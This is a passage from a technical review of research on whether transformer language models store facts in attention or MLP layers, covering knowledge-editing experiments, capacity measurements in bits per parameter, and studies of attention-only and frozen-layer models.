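| 10,000 | 92.8% → 93.5% | 71.4% → 68.6% |

Editing attention improved results slightly on reworded prompts but did more damage to facts about similar subjects. Li and colleagues conclude from this that attention stores "a small amount of factual knowledge" alongside general extraction patterns.

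The experiment doesn't establish how much factual information the attention weights store. Editing the MLP weights alone already produced the new answer on at least 99.5% of the original prompts, so editing attention as well could add almost nothing. The extra damage may also have come from changing more weights. Even an edit to attention alone would show only whether its weights can hold a new fact.

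*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends editing both attention and MLP weights. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, restoring attention outputs had the strongest effect in roughly the first five layers, and restoring MLP outputs had the strongest effect in the middle layers. Its method divides each edit between attention and MLP layers in proportion to these effects. The paper reports more successful edits and better preservation of other knowledge than with existing methods, whereas PMET's test showed extra damage.

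The two groups used different models and chose their attention layers differently, and either difference might explain why they disagree. Liu and colleagues interpret the early attention effect as evidence that attention stores facts but here, as in the other Qwen experiments, early attention may only be assembling the subject's name.

Intervening on attention can also change a model's answer without changing any weights. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found that after an edit, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. They then changed facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B by steering the activations around attention during a run. Such steering can work even if the original fact is stored elsewhere in the model.

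*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that, after an edit, some later attention layers still raised the probability of the original answer, while MLP layers lowered it. The heads in those attention layers might store the old fact or read it from a part of the model that the edit left intact. Projecting their value-output matrices onto the vocabulary would show whether any head maps the subject directly to the old answer.

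## Can attention store facts when it has to?

Experiments on models without MLP layers show that attention can store facts, and mathematical constructions explain how. But training a standard model can store a fact in either attention or MLP layers, so these results don't establish whether attention stores facts when MLP layers are available.

### An MLP layer as attention over a fixed list

An MLP layer is closer in form to an attention head than it might seem. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, start from the MLP formula, drop its bias terms, and replace σ with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. The output is then

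m = softmax(x · W₁) · W₂ = Σₖ aₖ · (row k of W₂)

This describes an attention head that reads from a fixed list instead of the text. The keys and values are those from the key-value description of MLP layers, and aₖ is the attention weight on value k.

Replacing σ with softmax changes the calculation. Suppose x matches three keys with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If σ only sets negative numbers to zero, the layer multiplies the three values by 2, 1 and 0. With softmax, it multiplies them by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax weights add up to one, so a better match with one key reduces the weight on the others.

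Sukhbaatar and colleagues used this similarity to merge the attention and MLP layers. Each head in their model attends to both the text and a list of learned keys and values, called persistent vectors, which are the same for every text. If the list is as long as the MLP layer is wide, the merged layer has as many parameters as a standard block. They report that models built this way predicted Wikipedia text as well as standard transformers.

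The persistent vectors give attention the same kind of storage that the MLP layer provided. The experiment therefore shows that this storage doesn't need a separate layer, but it doesn't show that ordinary attention can store facts. To test whether it can, researchers have to remove the MLP layers without adding persistent vectors in their place.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) ran such a test in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies. Each person had a random three-part name, a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. Excluding the name, these details had about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so describing one person takes about 47.6 bits. Because the details were random, a model could not guess them and had to store them.

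They measured storage with a capacity ratio, in bits per parameter:

R = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and P is the number of parameters. The model's average loss on a name is p₁, and its average loss on all of one person's details is p₂. Only the tokens that carry facts count towards p₂, so predicting stock phrases correctly doesn't lower it.

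If a model has learned everything about one million people, p₂ is 0 and p₁ is the natural logarithm of one million. Each person then counts for 7.3 bits for the name and 47.6 bits for the details, which comes to about 55 million bits for all one million people. A model with 27.5 million parameters would have a ratio of 2 bits per parameter. Each nat of loss on the details would subtract 1.44 bits per person.

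Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording. The best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. Models without MLP layers came close to the same ratio, but they stored fewer facts in total than standard models of the same width and depth because MLP layers contain about two thirds of each standard block's parameters.

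Some of this information could be in the token vectors, which also count as parameters. But each part of a name had at most 1,000 options, so in a dataset of a million people, about 1,000 or more people shared any given part. The vector for "Anya" can't hold one particular Anya's birthday, so attention has to combine the parts of the name.

Attention can store facts because its weights depend on pairs of tokens. A head at "Jordan" can attend strongly to "Michael" and write "basketball", while the same head at "Duncan" does not attend to "Michael" and writes something else.

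MLP layers mattered more when the models had seen each fact only 100 times. Standard models then stored about 1 bit per parameter. Removing the MLP layers reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them had almost no effect. Attention alone therefore seems to need more repetition to store the same amount.

This could affect where a standard model stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a large web crawl might state the capital of the United States a million times. It would state the owner of Beats Music far less often. If a model learns rarely stated facts faster with MLP layers, training may put them there even when attention has room for them.

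### How a matrix can store many facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show mathematically how attention weights could hold so much. Their starting point is a single matrix that maps each input to its own output:

W = Σₓ (input vector x)ᵀ · (output vector for x)

If the input vectors were all at right angles to each other, multiplying one of them by W would return exactly the output vector paired with it. A space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors. Random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles to each other, so W can store far more associations if the right output only needs to score higher than the others.

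As a rough estimate, the right output scores about 1, and the other N associations add random noise of about √N / d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 associations, the noise is about 0.1, so the right output should still score highest. With 100,000 associations, the noise is about 0.32, and some of the many wrong outputs would probably score above 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of associations can grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, d², if each input has a different output.

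The same approach works for the narrower matrices in attention heads. By a similar estimate, a head the size of those in GPT-2 XL (rank 64, 1,600 dimensions) could store 1,000 random associations with noise of about 0.1. A head's limited rank therefore doesn't prevent it from storing the hundreds of associations that Geva and colleagues found in their knowledge hubs.

### Either kind of layer can hold the facts

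Nichani and colleagues then studied a task that resembles factual recall. Each text contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the right answer at the end. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no answer belongs to two relations. The token vectors are random, so nothing in them links a subject to its answers.

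They prove that there are two ways for the transformer to answer every prompt correctly. In the table, d is the width of the vectors, and "about" means ignoring logarithmic factors.

| | Attention alone | Attention with an MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads × size of each head | at least about S + R | at least about S + R |
| Vector width d | at least about R and about D | only logarithmic factors |
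| MLP width | none | at least about the largest number of facts that share an answer |
| MLP width × d | none | at least about S × R |
| Where the facts are | value-output matrices | MLP layer |

With 1,000 subjects, 50 relations and at most 50 answers per relation, there are 50,000 facts. Without the logarithmic factors, attention alone would need heads with a combined size of 1,050 and vectors of width 50, and the product of these, 52,500, is close to the number of facts.

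Both designs use attention to find the subject and relation. Each head is assigned some of the subject and relation tokens, attends strongly to those, and ignores the rest of the text.

In the attention-only design, the value-output matrices then map each token to the sum of all answers it could lead to. Suppose the model stores capitals and currencies. "France" adds 1 to the scores of "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 1 to the scores of "Paris", "Tokyo" and every other capital. "Paris" therefore scores 2, and everything else scores at most 1. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Pythia, where subject heads and relation heads both boost the right answer.

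The example also shows why no answer can belong to two relations. Suppose a person was born in Paris and died in London, and both cities are possible answers for both relations. When the prompt asks where the person died, the subject and the relation each add 1 to both cities. The two cities tie, so this design can't choose between them.

In the design with an MLP layer, attention copies the subject and relation vectors unchanged, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. This matches the division-of-labour view, but the attention-only design also answers correctly.

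To test the theory, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer models of many shapes and measured how many facts each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. This number grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. In another experiment, with 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, but only as long as the model had enough attention parameters to pick out the subject and relation.

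Attention was therefore necessary in every case, but the MLP layer was not. The experiments also suggest that a model can store facts in both at once, because it only needed enough parameters in total. The researchers leave open whether larger language models work this way.

Training might not be able to find a design that works in theory. Nichani and colleagues prove that training brings the loss of a simplified attention-only model to zero. The model first learns which answers suit the relation, so it might name a random capital for France, and only later learns to use the subject. The proof assumes enough dimensions for all the token vectors to be at right angles to each other, so it doesn't show that training can reach the high capacity of the random-vector designs.

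*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) proves a more general but smaller guarantee. A single attention layer can memorize the next token for at least H · dₕ + d different texts of any length, where H is the number of heads, dₕ is the size of each head, and d is the embedding size. For a layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 XL, the guarantee is 25 × 64 + 1,600 = 3,200 texts. In the paper's experiments, memorization grew faster with model size than the guaranteed minimum.

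Dana and colleagues also compared an attention-only model with a model that had one attention head and an MLP layer. With the same number of parameters, the attention-only model memorized more token pairs. They think this is because the MLP layer was harder to train and had not reached its full potential. Allen-Zhu and Li found the opposite with 100 exposures, so whether attention or MLP layers learn faster may depend on the model and the task. Dana and colleagues expect MLP layers to have the advantage in large language models.

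### What is lost when the MLP layers go

Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, tested attention-only models on text rather than lists of facts. Removing the MLP layers also reduces a model's parameters and computation, so they compared one attention-only design with three standard ones. The attention-only model had 20 layers and 24.1 million parameters. All the models in the table trained on 105 billion tokens from a synthetic corpus with a lot of written-out reasoning, using a learning rate tuned for each design.

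| Standard model has the same | Layers | Parameters | Lead over the attention-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87.1 million | 0.470 nats |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 nats |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24.1 million | about 0.0055 nats |

Removing only the MLP layers increased the loss by 0.47 nats, which made perplexity 60% higher. But the standard model in that comparison had 3.6 times as many parameters. With equal parameters, the attention-only model's perplexity was only about 0.5% higher. So the MLP layers helped mostly by adding parameters, which worked almost as well in extra attention layers. The attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token as the standard model of the same size.

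The small gap came from two pairs of training runs, with leads of 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In a third pair, the attention-only model led by 0.049 nats because the standard model became unstable near the end of training. The gap also shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results on repetition would suggest. The gap stayed near 0.02 nats for models with 16 million to 57 million parameters outside the token vectors, all trained on 31.5 billion tokens.

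### Where each design leads

Each training document had a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer. After 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was slightly better than the standard model of equal size on the reasoning and the answers, but worse by 0.038 nats per token on the questions. Ndubuaku and colleagues explain that a question has little text before it, so the model has to rely on what is in its weights.

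They had wrongly predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorization exercises. After 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model did worse on those answers and better on answers it could find or work out from the prompt. By 105 billion tokens, it led on every type of answer, including memorization. The models had already seen about 99.9% of these documents in training, so the comparison tests what they retained rather than how well they handle new text. This is useful evidence that attention can retain facts.

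The deficit on questions is weaker evidence about facts, because predicting the opening words of a question requires information about which topics and phrasings are common and may not require any particular fact. Ndubuaku and colleagues treat this prediction as recall from the weights, which includes much more than links between subjects and attributes.

They also compared the designs on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The standard models in this table have the same number of parameters as the attention-only ones.

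| Training text | Test | Attention-only | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning corpus, 31 billion tokens | LAMBADA | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Reasoning corpus, 31 billion tokens | SciQ | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Reasoning corpus, 105 billion tokens | LAMBADA | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| Reasoning corpus, 105 billion tokens | SciQ | 74.2% | 66.1% |
| Educational web pages, 31 billion tokens | LAMBADA | 20.3% | 18.1% |
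| Educational web pages, 31 billion tokens | SciQ | 70.5% | 70.7% |

The SciQ results on the reasoning corpus fit the idea that attention is good at finding information in a prompt. The LAMBADA results are harder to interpret. Ndubuaku and colleagues say that models trained on the reasoning corpus need recall for LAMBADA, because its passages are unlike their training text. But the 87-million-parameter standard model also scored only 11.1%, although it had far more capacity to store facts and the lowest loss. When trained on web pages, the attention-only model did better on LAMBADA. The researchers conclude that the training text affects whether a task depends on stored information or on the prompt.

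The web pages also provided a better test of their explanation. Web text often gives a model little useful context, so they predicted before training that the standard model would lead by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. It led by 0.040, which supports the idea that MLP layers help when the context is uninformative, although the result comes from only one pair of models.

These models were small, with at most 87 million parameters, and they scored at chance on MMLU, so the study can't show how attention-only models would do on difficult factual questions. Ndubuaku and colleagues expect a wider gap in larger models trained on text with more facts.

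### Signs that storage moves to attention

To see how the models adapted, Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix during training. If gₖ are the strengths of a matrix's independent directions and g₁ is the largest, then

stable rank = Σₖ gₖ² / g₁²

A matrix with four directions of strength 2 has a stable rank of 4. If one direction has a strength of 2 and the other three have a strength of 1, the stable rank is 1.75. A higher value means that the matrix makes substantial use of more directions.

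The query and key matrices, which determine where heads read, settled within the first quarter of training. The matrices that write to the residual stream continued to gain stable rank for much longer. This happened in the second MLP matrix, W₂, in standard models and in the attention output matrix in attention-only models, where no other matrix writes to the residual stream. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that storage moves to the attention output matrix when there are no MLP layers.

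This fits the evidence that attention-only models retain facts, but stable rank measures how many directions a matrix uses, not what they represent. The extra directions could store facts or grammar, or give a head more ways to transform what it has read. A more direct test of the explanation would be to look up subjects in the value-output matrices, or to change one fact there and check whether the others remain intact.

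They also argue that an attention layer can only select and move content from the context, because its output is a linear function of what it reads once the attention weights are fixed. The output is linear in that sense, but a linear function can perform a lookup, as the head in the Jordan and Pelé example does.

### Freezing layers instead of removing them

Dong and colleagues kept every layer but froze some weights during training. One model had its MLP weights frozen at their random starting values. Another had its query and key weights frozen at theirs, but its heads' attention could still vary with the text. A third model, MixiT, mixed information between positions in a fixed random pattern that did not depend on the text.

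In the memorization test, the models had to learn 262,144 random pairs, each containing 9 bits of information. In the retrieval test, the prompt contained up to 30 pairs, and the models had to retrieve one of them.

| | Standard | Frozen MLP | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the prompt | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Memorized pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
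| Trainable parameters | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |
| Bits per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

One sentence in the paper attributes the figure of 1.13 to the model with frozen queries and keys, but the accuracy and parameter count show that it belongs to the model with the frozen MLP.

The results seem at first to support the division-of-labour view. Freezing the MLP layers left retrieval intact but severely reduced memorization. MixiT's fixed attention pattern nearly eliminated retrieval, but the model still memorized two thirds of the pairs. MixiT also matched or slightly exceeded the standard model on ten-digit addition and on judging whether reviews were positive, so neither task needed attention that responds to the text. Such attention did matter for predicting ordinary text. On educational web pages, MixiT's perplexity was about 2.8 times the standard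 model's, while freezing only the queries and keys raised perplexity by about 12%.

The memorization results don't separate attention from MLP layers as cleanly, because both models with restricted attention could still learn what their heads output through the value weights, even though they couldn't learn where to attend. Some of the pairs they memorized may therefore be stored in the value-output matrices, where Nichani and colleagues' attention-only design stores its facts.

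The model with frozen MLP layers still memorized about 50,000 pairs, so its attention weights and token vectors must have held a lot of information. It stored less per parameter than Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their models had no random MLP layers that could interfere with what attention wrote, and the data and training also differed.

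Freezing the query and key weights removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but reduced the number of memorized pairs by 31%. The true effect could be larger, because the standard model had memorized every pair and might have been able to learn more. Dong and colleagues base their claim of collaboration on this gap.

### Capacity and use

The capacity results rule out one argument for the division-of-labour view, that MLP layers must store the facts because attention can't, but they don't show that a model with both kinds of layer uses attention for storage. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists storage in MLP layers and storage in attention as the two main hypotheses, and evidence that either one can work doesn't rule out the other.

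When a standard model is nearly full, its capacity gives some evidence of where it stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached about 2 bits per parameter with full-size, smaller or no MLP layers. If only MLP weights stored facts, the ratio should have fallen as their share of the parameters fell. If MLP layers have two thirds of a model's parameters and store at most 2.3 bits per parameter, they can supply only about 1.5 of the 2 bits, and attention or the token vectors must hold the rest. The 2.3 limit was measured on whole models and might not apply to MLP weights separately, but the calculation suggests that a full model stores facts in more than one kind of layer.

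It's unclear how close ordinary language models are to their capacity for storing facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. Such a model might have room for all of those facts in its MLP layers. But it also has to learn grammar, reasoning and much else from its training text, and these take up some of the same parameters.

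Models without MLP layers are also a poor guide to where standard models store facts, because training adapts to whatever layers are available. For example, the long growth in stable rank occurred in the MLP matrices when the model had them and in the attention output matrix when it didn't. Tests that retrain a model after pruning its heads have the same problem.

To find out which layers a model uses, researchers have to change those layers after training and see which answers change. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole MLP layer in one-layer transformers with one that stored different facts. The models gave the new answers accurately without further training, and the loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. Since replacing the MLP layer changed the answers, the facts must have been stored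 there rather than in attention.

But Dugan and colleagues had modified the transformer architecture so that these models would learn to use an MLP layer for recall. They also found that the MLP layers that store the most facts are not the easiest for a transformer to use, so even an MLP layer with high capacity won't necessarily be used. Nguyen and colleagues' weight swap is a similar test on models that weren't designed this way.

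A combined experiment could test whether standard models store facts in attention only when they run out of capacity. Researchers could train identical models on enough biographies to fill a tenth, half or all of their capacity, then erase each person's details, but not their identity, from the vectors that the heads read. If the hypothesis is right, the heads should still write the correct details in the full models but not in the models with plenty of spare capacity.
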